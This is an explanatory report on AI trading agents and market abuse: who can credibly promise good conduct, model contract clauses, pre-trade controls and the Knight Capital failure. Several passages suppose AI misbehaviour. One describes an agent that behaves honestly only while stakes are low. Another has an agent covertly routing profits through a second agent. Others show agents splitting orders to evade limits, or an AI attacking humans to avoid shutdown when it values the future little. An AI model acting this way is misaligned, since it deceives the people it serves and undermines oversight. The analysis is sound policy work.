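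Reputation is the most familiar mechanism, but a good record doesn't guarantee future behavior, as the firm that broke its promise in the seventh year shows. An AI that expects the stakes to rise has reason to behave well while they are low, whatever it will do later. One reader objected that if early honesty were such poor evidence, fewer systems would behave honestly just to build a reputation, and early honesty would become better evidence again. This may be true where honesty requires giving up a lot. A trading agent that manages $2,000 gives up little by not manipulating the market, so its clean record is weak evidence of how it would behave with $2 billion.

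### When a company's agents may break its word

The rules an AI is trained to follow matter even when a company makes the promise, because a company acts only through its agents. This is the central argument about agreements in the literature on "law-following AI", a proposal to train AI systems to obey the law even when breaking it would benefit the people they work for.

A trading firm's promise not to spoof means little if its AI agent will spoof whenever that is profitable. The same problem would arise if companies X and Y agreed to split the profits from their AI systems, but Y gave its agent the sole aim of making Y's shareholders richer. The agent could set up a second agent that secretly earns money elsewhere and sends it directly to those shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X could not easily claim its half. X can foresee this and will refuse the deal, even if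 Y's directors are sincere.

Supporters of law-following AI would have both companies use only agents trained to obey the law and tell those agents that the agreement binds them. A neutral inspector would examine the agents and how they were developed, and would be sworn to secrecy so that neither company could steal the other's technology. If a term was unclear, the agents would follow the stricter reading.

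These conditions would improve both ability and verification if developers could reliably train agents to obey the law. Someone must also decide whose law applies when a British customer's agent trades on an American exchange. Under the stricter reading, an agent unsure whether a cancellation might look like spoofing could leave outdated orders in the book and lose money on them.

### Contract rights for AI systems

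If an AI cannot make a binding promise because it has no legal standing, legislators could give it the standing to make contracts, which companies already have. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher (not the economist who ran the collusion experiments), argue for this in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Their argument is about future systems that pursue their own goals and that people might want to switch off or retrain.

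They argue that such a system and the people around it would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is safer if it disables the other first. Contract rights, together with the property rights that make contracts worth having, would let the two sides trade. Each trade would benefit both, and the prospect of more trades would give each side a reason not to attack the other.

The argument depends on how much the AI values the future. Suppose an attack would bring it a one-time gain of 14 and end all trade, while peaceful trade brings it 2 in every period. At a discount factor of 0.9, trade is worth 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20, so peace is better for the AI. At 0.8, trade is worth 10, so the AI attacks. It also attacks at 0.9 if people no longer have much to offer and trade brings it only 1 per period.

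An AI that can own property could post a deposit of, say, $1 million and forfeit it if it spoofed. But it could also build up a fortune, and some writers want AI systems kept out of markets because of that danger. Losing the deposit would also deter only a system that makes plans for the money, which current language models probably don't do in any stable way. If the AI has copies, it is also unclear whether all of them should be penalized for what one did.

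Giving AIs contract rights could also let a firm assign its riskiest trading to an AI that legally owned only $10,000 and leave the victims to sue the AI. To prevent this, legislators would have to keep the firm liable as well, and market participants would then rely mainly on the firm's promise. Contract rights may be worth considering for the future systems that Salib and Goldstein have in mind, but they do not make a current trading agent's promise credible.

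### A promise from the developer

A developer is a legal person with assets to lose, and it can change the conduct of every account that uses a model by changing that model. It can also monitor the models it hosts, which Anthropic has shown can uncover deception outside finance. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The same methods could spread a false story about a company.

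The published policies of Anthropic and OpenAI do not name market manipulation or insider dealing, but rely on broader prohibitions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (effective 12 November 2026) forbids users to "violate any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". It also bans fraudulent schemes, misleading information about any person or entity, misuse of confidential data, and planting disguised content in the sources from which AI systems draw answers. Together these rules cover most deliberate abuse, including the kind of poisoned forum posts that worried the AFM. Anthropic's help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) comes closest to addressing trading, with a ban on "unauthorized, illegal, or fraudulent financial transactions".

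OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, similarly prohibit "illicit activities" and "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Neither company explains how these words apply to an agent that discovers an abusive strategy while its user believes it is trading honestly.

Both companies also require human involvement in some financial uses. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review any personalised recommendation to buy or sell a particular investment before someone relies on it, but not when the model carries out a decision a person has already made. It is unclear how a private investor who asks Claude for advice on her own savings would meet this requirement. OpenAI forbids users to automate high-stakes financial actions without human review. Users who give an agent a large account and let it trade unattended may therefore be breaking OpenAI's policy without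 realising it. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England told a conference in June that human review is unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading, as Adoni reported.

In June 2026, Anthropic's consumer terms went further and barred customers from relying on its services "to buy or sell securities". Yet most of the brokers and platforms in Adoni's count let customers connect Claude to their accounts. Businesses use Claude under separate terms, so not every connection breaches the consumer terms. But many customers probably ignore the clause, so it gives the market little assurance, even if it protects the developer against customers who lose money.

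A usage policy is a set of promises that users make to the developer. Anthropic says it "may" warn, limit or suspend a user who breaks the rules, but it does not commit to doing so. An investor who loses money to a Claude agent's spoofing could not easily point to anything Anthropic had promised her. Anthropic and OpenAI can also change their policies, and both reserve the right to make exceptions, OpenAI for approved partners and Anthropic for some government customers. To make a real commitment, a developer would have to state what it will do itself, such as testing each new version for market abuse before release and acting on reports within a fixed time.

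### The developer's own interests

A developer might have reason to break such a commitment, for example if it trades for its own account. Because it hosts its customers' agents, it could learn which shares thousands of them are about to buy. If their orders would raise a share's price by 0.2%, the developer could buy $1 million of the shares first, sell them to its customers after the rise, and make up to $2,000 before costs. It could repeat this every day with the shares of hundreds of companies. It could also train its model to speak well of companies whose shares it owned.

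The usage policies do not cover this conflict, because they govern customers. A developer could remove most of it by promising not to trade other companies' securities for itself. It could keep such a promise, and an auditor with access to its bank and brokerage records could check that it did.

Employees create a second conflict of interest because they know about releases in advance. Someone who had shorted $50,000 of Thomson Reuters shares before they fell on the news of Anthropic's legal plug-ins would have made about $8,000 in a day.

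Anthropic has considered controlling how its staff trade the company's own shares. Mint carried a report that it might require all employees to sell their Anthropic stock through preset plans after it goes public, though the report did not establish whether the company had decided. These 10b5-1 plans, named after an American securities rule, fix the timing, amount and price of sales in advance, so an employee cannot rush to sell on bad news. Companies usually require them only of top executives and some finance and legal staff.

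Such plans would reduce the temptation to trade Anthropic's own shares on inside information, but they would not stop an employee from betting against Thomson Reuters. To prevent that, a developer would need to list the companies each release might affect and forbid informed staff from trading those companies' shares until the announcement. Compliance is harder to verify for employees than for the developer's own account, because an employee can trade through a relative.

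### How far voluntary pledges bind

AI developers' promises about other dangers give some idea of how a voluntary pledge on markets would fare. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

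Anthropic was able to pause, but its incentive changed, much as it does for a firm that restrains itself when its rival does not. It changed its pledge openly, which was better than breaking it secretly because others could adjust. But a promise that its maker can rewrite when keeping it becomes a disadvantage offers the least protection when the temptation to break it is strongest. A pledge on market conduct would be more credible if changing it required several months' notice or the consent of an outsider such as an exchange.

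The White House accord of September 2026 had more signatories and less precise wording. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document describing four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance.

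A former negotiator for CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticised the accord in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, and the critic said any government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove them false. In the critic's reading, the companies used "will" only to promise regular meetings. The longer extracts in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* include one firmer statement, that the companies "are committed to doing this".

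That statement might matter legally. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that public commitments could allow the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to punish a company that breaks them. The argument is plausible for a specific promise. If a developer announced that an outside auditor tests every model for spoofing and no auditor did, the agency could show that the statement was false. It would have much more trouble showing that a company's stated belief about what companies should do was false.

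The accord would not help investors in any case, because it does not list market abuse as a risk. The risks it lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways. Its signatories could extend the external audits to trading conduct. That would help with verification, but the companies could still drop the whole arrangement.

### When a pact becomes a cartel

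If only one developer makes a pledge, its rivals could take advantage, so developers or trading firms might prefer to pledge jointly. Competition law limits what they can agree to. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition, and a good motive does not automatically excuse such an agreement.

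A joint promise not to spoof carries little risk, because spoofing is already illegal and isn't a legitimate way to compete. The risk is greater when the parties agree on how to trade. If market makers agreed that their AI systems would never quote a spread below five cents, "to keep markets stable", customers would pay more. An agreement to trade less aggressively could likewise impose by contract the restraint that algorithms learned in the collusion experiments. If all the leading developers agreed to keep their models out of share trading, brokers that offer agent accounts would lose their main suppliers at once, and a competition authority might treat the agreement as a boycott.

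Meetings to draft safety standards can also create antitrust risk if the participants exchange prices, customer lists or launch dates. By sharing launch dates, they would also learn information that could move other companies' shares. Competitors are safer if they publish a standard that anyone can adopt, limit it to conduct that harms the market, and decide separately how to run their businesses. They are safest if a regulator imposes the rule on all of them.

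### A promise from the user

Robinhood holds customers solely responsible for their agents, and Anthropic's policy makes users responsible for the actions their agents take through tools and connected systems. Sophie Gerber, who runs the Australian regulatory reporting company TRAction, also told Adoni that if you give an agent permission, you are "responsible for its actions as though you did it yourself".

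This rule makes sense because the user decides whether to connect an agent, what to tell it and how much money to give it. If users could blame the software, a manipulator could escape responsibility by phrasing his plan as a prompt. Robinhood also lets customers limit the money and assets an agent can reach, see what it does and disconnect it immediately. The agent shows customers its orders "when appropriate" before placing them.

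But a private investor cannot supervise a busy agent. Qwen made about 142 trades per trading day in Alpha Arena. If a customer took three minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about seven hours a day, longer than the six-and-a-half-hour main session on American exchanges. The customer would also have to recognise abuse, which professional investigators often find difficult. A customer also cannot inspect or retrain the model, or notice when thousands of other accounts are placing the same order.

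Making private investors solely responsible for their agents may not give them much incentive to be careful, because they can lose only what they own. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500,000 of harm to other traders, and careful supervision would prevent it at a cost of $200 in the user's time. The expected harm is $500, so supervision is worthwhile for society. But a user with assets of $50,000 has an expected loss of only $50, which is less than supervision would cost her. Even a $5 million fine wouldn't change that. Compulsory insurance could help, as could making the broker pay for part of the harm.

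Verification is easier because brokers keep records of every order. Robinhood told Adoni that its support staff can compare what a customer asked an agent to do with what the agent did. Christiana Aristidou, a technology lawyer, said the outcome of a dispute may depend on whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. This would require records of the user's instructions, the data the agent received, the version of the model and any warnings or blocks. With these records, an investigator could tell whether the user asked for a pump-and-dump or asked for "steady growth" and the agent ran a pump-and-dump without being told to.

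Professional users are much better able to take responsibility for a model. A bank or hedge fund can test a model before using it, employ people to watch it, and pay for the harm it does. The firm may also lose its licence if it fails to control the model. Sole responsibility suits such a firm reasonably well, provided the developer tells it about the model's known faults.

Aristidou's prediction is a better guide for private investors. She expects responsibility to depend on who has capability, control and the ability to prevent harm. A private investor can reasonably promise to give honest instructions, leave safeguards on and stop an agent after a warning. The broker can promise to block plainly abusive orders, and the developer can answer for how the model behaves when the user has done nothing wrong. A court might divide the blame differently.

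| Who promises | Ability to keep the promise | Incentive to keep it later | Verification by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | Partial: trained-in rules make abuse less likely, but retraining can weaken them | Weak: it owns nothing and has no legal duties | Poor from inside the model; better from its orders |
| The developer | Good for models it hosts; poor for models that others download and alter | Mixed: it has assets and a reputation to lose, but also rivals, possible trading profits and the power to rewrite its pledges | Good if outside auditors have access; otherwise poor |
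| The user | Good for professional firms; for private investors, limited to instructions, money and disconnection | Strong for firms with capital and a licence; weaker for people with few assets | Good where brokers keep records of both instructions and orders |

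## Writing the terms of the commitment

When a developer, a firm or a private investor makes the commitment, its wording determines which trades it prohibits and whether an outsider can recognise a breach. Drafters can borrow from the undertakings that people in finance already sign to limit when and how they trade.

### Undertakings already used in finance

A lock-up is the simplest form of commitment. When a company first sells shares to the public, its founders and early investors usually agree not to sell theirs for a fixed period, often about six months. The agreement is easy to check because it specifies the holder, the shares and the end date, and the holder's reasons for selling don't matter. If it is carelessly drafted, the holder can still use other instruments to bet that the share price will fall.

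Information barriers restrict what people can learn. For example, a bank that advises on mergers and also trades shares keeps its advisers and traders apart. The American insider-dealing rule (eCFR, *Trading "on the basis of" material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*) gives a firm a defence if the individual who decided on the trade was unaware of the inside information and the firm had reasonable policies to prevent trading on it.

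The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, has stricter conditions for treating a company and its part-owner as separate traders. According to the CFTC's *No-Action Relief from certain Position Aggregation Requirements under Commission Regulation 150.4* (2017), neither may know the other's trading decisions, they must work in separate locations, and they must use separately developed trading systems. Two agents that run on the same model would probably fail the last condition, even if they never exchanged a message.

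Preset trading plans, such as the 10b5-1 plans that Anthropic considered for its staff, can use a formula or computer program to set the amount, price and date of trades instead of listing each one, or leave the decisions to someone who lacks the inside information. Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before the first trade, and most other people must wait 30. Any change to the amount, price or timing counts as a new plan and restarts the wait. Willkie's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 10b5-1 Insider Trading Plans and Related Disclosures* (2023) notes that the same applies to a change in the plan's algorithm that affects any of the three.

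An agent's code could serve as a preset plan. The instruction "Buy $100 of this share whenever it falls 2% in a day" would easily qualify as one. "Buy promising technology shares" probably would not, because a language model may choose different trades each time it reads the instruction.

### Which systems and instruments

If a commitment covers "AI trading", people will argue over which programs are AI. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, avoids this problem by treating trading as algorithmic if a program sets any part of an order, such as its timing, price or size, even if a person approves the order before it goes out. This test suits a commitment too, because a customer who clicks "approve" 142 times a day is not really deciding on each order. The test doesn't cover a chatbot that only suggests shares, so the commitment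 needs separate terms for the information the chatbot gives.

The terms should also cover related instruments. Suppose an agent holds options that gain $100,000 for every $1 rise in a share. It buys 5,000 shares, which pushes the price up by five cents, so the options gain $5,000. It later loses $500 selling the shares. Anyone who checked only the share trades would see a $500 loss and no motive for pushing up the price.

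### Purpose, effect or recorded facts

A ban based on purpose would require proof of what an AI model intended, and a ban based on effect would stop a pension fund from making purchases that move prices.

Another approach is to define the abuse by facts that records can show. For example, the American insider-dealing rule tests whether the trader was aware of inside information when trading, so nobody has to prove that the information caused the trade. For an AI agent, the equivalent test is whether the information was in its instructions, its memory or a file it had opened.

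To identify spoofing, a drafter could ask whether an order would still serve the customer's instructions if no other trader could see it. An honest bid would, because it might still buy shares cheaply, but a large bid from an agent instructed to sell would not.

### Limits and exceptions

A numerical limit needs to specify a quantity, a baseline, and a period. "1% of daily volume" is ambiguous because it could refer to the usual volume or today's. If 2,000,000 of a company's shares usually trade each day but only 500,000 trade today, 1% of the usual volume is 20,000 shares, or 4% of today's. The limit should also apply to the total of an order that is split into pieces. ESMA expects firms to check the running total as well as each piece before orders reach the market. Staying under the limit should never count as proof of honest trading.

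The commitment needs exceptions for market makers and hedgers. India penalises traders who send too many orders relative to their trades, but since April 2026 it has excluded orders that designated market makers' algorithms place for market making, according to Outlook Money's *Sebi Revises Order-To-Trade Ratio Framework For Algo Trading*. The CFTC similarly exempts genuine hedging from its limits on the size of a trader's position. Both exceptions lift a numerical limit but leave bans on deception in place, and the commitment should do the same. A hedge should also match a recorded risk. A company that expects to receive €10 million can sell €10 million in advance to fix the exchange rate, but selling more than that would be a bet on the rate.

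Most of a company's treasury trades, such as converting currency or investing spare cash, need only the same exception. Share buybacks are riskier because the company knows its results before investors do. The American waiting periods for preset trading plans do not apply to the company itself, so a commitment for a treasury agent should include a waiting period.

### Acting through others

An agent could obey its own limits and get someone else to break them. The CFTC's rules on position limits offer a model for preventing this. Willkie's *CFTC Finalizes Position Aggregation Rules* (2016) explains that a trader must generally count toward its limit all positions in accounts it controls or owns at least 10% of, as well as the positions of anyone with whom it has an express or implied agreement.

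According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a customer can hold up to ten individual accounts, and the agent can read all of them but trade in only one. The agent could therefore place a buy order to match a sell order that the customer had placed by hand in another account. To cover such cases, a commitment should treat all of the customer's accounts as one and forbid the agent to use other agents or people to do anything it is forbidden to do itself. These terms would still miss tacit collusion, which involves no agreement.

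### Updates, records and remedy

A model update can change how an agent trades while the commitment stays the same. ESMA advises firms to consider retesting after a material change, such as retraining a model, replacing an outside provider or trading new instruments. It also warns that small changes can add up. Suppose each of ten updates increases an agent's typical order by 4%. If the commitment requires a new test only when a single update changes order size by at least 5%, the agent would never be retested, even though its orders would have grown by 48%. The firm should therefore compare each version with the last one that passed a test.

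A firm that rents a model might not learn of an update unless the developer announces it. ESMA expects firms to be able to suspend trading without an outside provider's consent.

FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has warned that agents may go beyond what users intended and make decisions that are hard to follow, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends logs that identify the version of the system and reveal any tampering. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists a tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, so a log could easily show whether the agent placed the order after a warning.

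The terms must also specify who receives a report of a breach, how soon, and what happens next. Giving up the profit is not enough, because other traders can lose more than the violator gains. The spoofer who made $5,000 a day, for example, cost other traders $50,000.

### Two model clauses

The clauses below are illustrations, not legal advice, and their numbers would need testing. The first is for a firm that runs an agent to trade listed shares for a customer.

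1. This clause applies to every order in a listed share, or in an instrument whose value depends on one, if the agent sets the order's timing, price or size.
2. The agent must not place an order that would fail to serve the customer's instructions if other traders could not see it.
3. The agent must not publish a claim about a company without good reason to believe it, and must disclose any position the customer holds in that company.
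4. The agent must not trade a share while its instructions, memory or opened files contain confidential information about the company. It may carry out a plan that the customer fixed before the information arrived and at least 30 days before the trade.
5. The agent must not buy or sell more than 1% of a share's average daily volume in one day, counting all the customer's accounts. Designated market making and recorded hedges are exempt from this limit only.
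6. The agent must not use another agent, account or person to do what this clause forbids.
7. The firm must test the agent again after any change that could alter its trading, and compare it with the last version that passed.
8. The firm must keep the agent's instructions, information, model version, warnings and orders for five years. If it suspects a breach, it must stop the agent at once, tell the broker within two business days, and compensate traders who lost money.

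The second is for the developer of a general-purpose model.

1. This clause applies to every version of the model that the developer hosts.
2. The developer must train the model to refuse to plan or carry out spoofing, deliberate self-matching, insider dealing or the spread of false reports, even at the developer's own request.
3. The model may analyse companies, help to publish honest opinions and help customers trade.
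4. The developer must not trade on what customers' requests reveal, or pass one customer's confidential information to another through memory or training.
5. An outside auditor must test each version for these abuses before release, and the developer must tell brokers which version their customers' agents use.
6. If the orders of all hosted agents in one share reach 10% of its average daily volume in a day, the developer must tell the exchange immediately.
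7. The developer must investigate any reported breach within ten business days, publish the result, and keep a faulty version from trading until it passes a new test.

### Testing the clauses on four cases

A pension fund wants to buy 100,000 shares of a company whose daily trading volume is 2,000,000 shares. Its agent may buy at most 20,000 a day, so the purchase takes five days. The purchase breaks neither clause, although each day's buying shifts the price by about 0.2% in a stock that typically moves 2% a day. The delay could cost the fund money, because the price may rise for other reasons before the fund has finished buying.

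Suppose an agent instructed to buy 5,000 shares bids $9.99 for them, then cancels two seconds later when the company reports poor sales. This is not a breach, because the order would have served the customer even if other traders could not see it. The same bid would be a breach if the customer had asked the agent to sell. An instruction such as "make money" is harder to apply because it could justify buying or selling, so the firm or auditor would have to look for a pattern in the agent's orders.

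Suppose an agent publishes a research note arguing, from a company's public accounts, that its debts are larger than investors think. The shares fall 6%, and the customer, who had bet on a fall, profits. Both clauses allow an honest note, but the trading agent must disclose the bet. The developer's clause is weaker here because someone can ask a chatbot to write the note and trade through an unconnected account. The model then has no information about the bet, so only the person who publishes the note can disclose it.

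If an agent sorting a customer's inbox opens a tip from a colleague that a listed company is about to receive a takeover offer, it must then stop choosing trades in that company's shares. A term that forbade only the "use" of confidential information would let the firm claim that the agent would have bought the shares anyway. The agent could still follow a fixed instruction, given two months earlier, to buy $100 of the shares after each 2% fall. The clause does not cover an unopened email, and the firm can best close this gap with an information barrier, by not connecting a trading agent to the inbox at all. The developer's clause stops the tip from reaching other customers, but it prevents this customer's trade only if the model identifies the trade as insider dealing.

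### Ten thousand small orders

Now suppose the same stock trades 2,000,000 shares a day and 10,000 agents each buy 500. Each order is 0.025% of the daily volume, one-fortieth of the 20,000 shares that the cap allows, so no agent breaches the trading clause. Together the agents buy 5,000,000 shares, or 2.5 days' volume. By the square-root rule, one agent alone would move the price by about 0.03%, and all of them by about 3.2%, though the rule is less reliable for orders this large.

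No single party is sure to see the total purchases. If the accounts are spread evenly over ten brokers, each broker sees purchases of 500,000 shares, a quarter of a normal day's volume. Brokers may also not be watching, and Robinhood (2026) states that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit customers' agents. A developer could count the orders if every agent used its hosted model, but Robinhood accepts agents from several developers. An exchange sees every order in its own book, but not which model produced it.

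Labels on orders would help. Since 1 April 2026, every algorithmic order in India has had to carry an ID assigned by the exchange, according to Angel One's *SEBI Algo Trading Rules*. However, many small investors share the same label. The National Stock Exchange of India's *FAQ Retail Algo* (2025) prescribes a tag beginning with twelve fours for retail investors' algorithmic orders. The exchange could add up these orders, but the tag would not show how many came from one model. Zerodha's *Explaining the latest SEBI algo trading regulations* adds that retail traders who connect their own programs need to register a strategy only if they trade at high frequency, so an agent that buys 500 shares once would not need to register.

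A limit on the total would therefore require brokers to label each order with its model and version, and a regulator or exchange to add up the orders across all brokers and trading venues within seconds. It would also need a rule for which orders to count together, and the CFTC has had trouble with such a rule. Since 2017 its regulations have required anyone who holds or controls several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" to add up the positions. Asset managers objected that they could not apply this phrase because the CFTC had not defined it. In August 2017 CFTC staff agreed not to enforce the requirement unless someone was wilfully evading position limits, and in 2025 they extended this relief until a new rule takes effect, as Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) reports. Even if enforced,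 the requirement would probably not apply to 10,000 customers who each control one account.

Finally, someone would have to divide the permitted amount among the agents. A combined cap of 1% would allow each agent two shares a day, so the full purchase would take 250 trading days, or about a year. If the cap were first come, first served, 40 agents would use up each day's allowance and the other 9,960 would get nothing that day. A cap of 10% would still spread the purchase over 25 trading days. If the agents were selling on bad news, the same cap would stop their customers from selling quickly as the price fell.

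For these reasons, the developer's clause requires a report at 10% instead of setting a cap. If all the agents use one developer's model, the report is due after 400 of them have placed orders. The exchange could then check whether the agents are reacting to a false story. But if all 10,000 place orders within a few seconds, the report will arrive too late to prevent the price move.

### Signs of a badly written term

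- It forbids a result that honest trading also produces, as in "the agent must not influence prices".
- It depends on a state of mind but requires no record that could show it, as in "the agent must not intend to mislead".
- It uses a phrase that the people bound by it cannot apply, such as "substantially identical".
- It sets a limit for each order or account, so that a trader can avoid it by dividing the trade.
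- It exempts a type of trader from every rule, as in "this clause does not apply to market makers".
- It makes every agent do the same thing at the same moment, as in "stop trading if the price falls 5%".
- It lets the party that made the promise change the model or the wording without telling anyone.
- It names nobody to receive a report, or sets no deadline or consequence.

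## Controls that stop an order before it reaches the market

Even a well-written term works only if the agent's orders are checked against it. If a clause caps purchases at 20,000 shares a day, a program at the firm or the broker has to count the shares and reject any order that would exceed the cap. An order passes through several such checks between the agent and the exchange, and none of them catches every violation.

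| Control | Who operates it | What it misses | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account permissions and spending limits | The customer sets them and the broker enforces them | Accounts at other brokers, and harmful orders that cost little | A trade in an asset or account that the customer had closed to the agent |
| Pre-trade controls on price, size and position | The trading firm, its broker, or both | The purpose of an order and the information behind it | Trades outside the limits, or limits that never reject anything |
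| Kill switch | The trading firm or its broker | Trades that have already happened | New orders after someone has used the switch |
| Circuit breaker | The exchange | The cause of a price move, and abuse that moves the price only slightly | Prices that go on falling after each halt |

### What the account allows

The first limits are built into the brokerage account. Besides the caps and the disconnect button that Robinhood gives its customers, Adoni lists fraud detection and spending controls. Robinhood customers can also choose to approve every credit-card purchase by hand. Other brokers give the agent a separate account or keep the agent out of the customer's wallets.

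These limits work outside the model, so they hold even if the agent misreads its instructions or follows malicious text planted in a web page. They protect the customer better than they protect the market. In the small company's order book from the start of this report, 250 shares were waiting at the best bid of $10.00. An agent with $10,000 could bid for four times as many, 1,000 shares, at $9.99, and would pay nothing if it cancelled the false bid in time. A spending limit therefore prevents a convincing spoof in a heavily traded share but may not in a thinly traded one.

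### Checks on price, size and position

The order then reaches automatic checks at the trading firm, the broker or both. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6, sets the detailed requirements. It supplements MiFID II, and the UK has kept its own version. Before a firm deploys an algorithm, it must set limits on how many instruments and trading venues the algorithm uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it can build up.

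In its February briefing, ESMA says firms should in principle apply five checks to every instrument that an algorithm trades:

- A price collar blocks orders too far from the current price. The FIX Trading Community, which maintains a message standard for electronic trading, notes that collars must work both order by order and over a period of time.
- A maximum order value limits the money in one order.
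- A maximum order volume limits the number of shares or contracts.
- A message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm can send.
- An execution throttle disables a strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a member of staff turns it back on.

For a $10 share, a 5% price collar would reject a buy order at $10.60, and a $50,000 value limit would reject an order for 6,000 shares. Firms must run these checks themselves rather than rely only on the exchange's.

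ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. It asks firms to set limits that account for the full range of trading signals an algorithm could produce, including those from reinforcement learning and generative AI. A programmer can often read a fixed-rule algorithm's code and work out the largest order it could send, but nobody can do that with a language model, so the limit has to hold whatever the model outputs.

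ESMA also expects a firm's compliance staff to have a general understanding of how its algorithms work, and expects the firm to be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. It wants national regulators to check that each firm's annual self-assessment covers its use of AI. A firm that rents a language model will struggle to explain why the model chose a particular trade, but it can still explain a limit of 1,000 shares. This is a reason to set tighter limits where the firm understands the model less. The EU AI Act does not currently list AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, though the EU reviews the list every year.

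A limit also has to be hard to override. ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which firms must have, from soft blocks, which it strongly recommends. A soft block warns the trader that an order is close to a limit, but the trader can dismiss the warning. A trader may not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit with its risk and compliance staff. Splitting a blocked order into smaller ones to get around the limit is also forbidden.

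In May 2022, a London trader at Citigroup who meant to sell $58 million of shares created a $444 billion basket of orders instead. The bank's systems blocked part of it, but $1.4 billion of shares were sold before the trader cancelled the rest, and prices in Nordic markets briefly crashed. The FCA later found that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it, and that no hard block had rejected the whole basket. ESMA now recommends that traders should have to actively do something to dismiss a warning, such as retyping the order.

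Making a trader retype an order to override a soft block gives little protection if an AI agent receives the warning, because the agent can retype the order in a fraction of a second. A firm that uses agents should send soft-block warnings to a person or treat them as hard blocks.

The American equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It covers brokers that have direct access to an exchange or provide it to customers. They must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price, their size or their duplication of earlier orders. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

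The EU has a similar rule for firms that let clients send orders to an exchange through the firm's own connection. The firm must run its own checks, separate from the client's, and only the firm may change them. Under both rules, a client's promise that its agent will behave does not relieve the firm of this duty.

None of these checks can detect an agent's reason for placing an order, so a purchase of 500 shares based on a stolen merger plan passes all of them. Firms can also easily set limits too loose to ever stop an order, which is why ESMA expects them to count how often each limit rejects one. If a limit has rejected nothing in a year, the agent may be careful, or the limit may be far too high.

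### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The failure of Knight Capital, a large American broker and market maker, on 1 August 2012 is the best-documented example of what a trading program can do when limits apply to the wrong thing, though it involved no AI system. The details below come from the SEC's 2013 order against the firm.

Knight's router took customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the exchanges. It once had a function called Power Peg, which kept sending child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete.

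| Date or time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers |
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg |
| From 27 July 2012 | Staff installed new code on the router's eight servers but missed one; the new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled"; it sent 97 such emails before the market opened |
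| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending child orders without counting them |
| Over the next 45 minutes | While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which started Power Peg on those too |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stopped the orders |

When 212 small customer orders set off the fault, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million, and the SEC later put it at more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

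A cap on the size of each order would not have helped, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares, which looks normal. The total was abnormal because each customer order led to nearly 19,000 trades on average. A check that compared the sum of the child orders with the parent customer order would have stopped the excess trading on the first customer order almost at once.

Knight also had a limit on its total position that might have stopped the orders. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. The account's holdings passed $6.6 billion. Knight had a tool that displayed positions too, but someone had to notice the problem and act.

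The running-total check that ESMA expects for split orders is meant to catch loops of this kind. An AI agent also needs this check because it may split an order without intending to evade a rule. If it receives a message that its 6,000-share order was too large, sending six orders for 1,000 shares each is an obvious way to finish the task.

### Testing language models behind a gate

Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, tested how such limits affect language models that have legitimate work to do. Their November preprint describes a simulated exchange with one instrument and one account under test. For each pre-trade control, which they call a gate, they measured what it prevented and how much honest trading was lost as a result.

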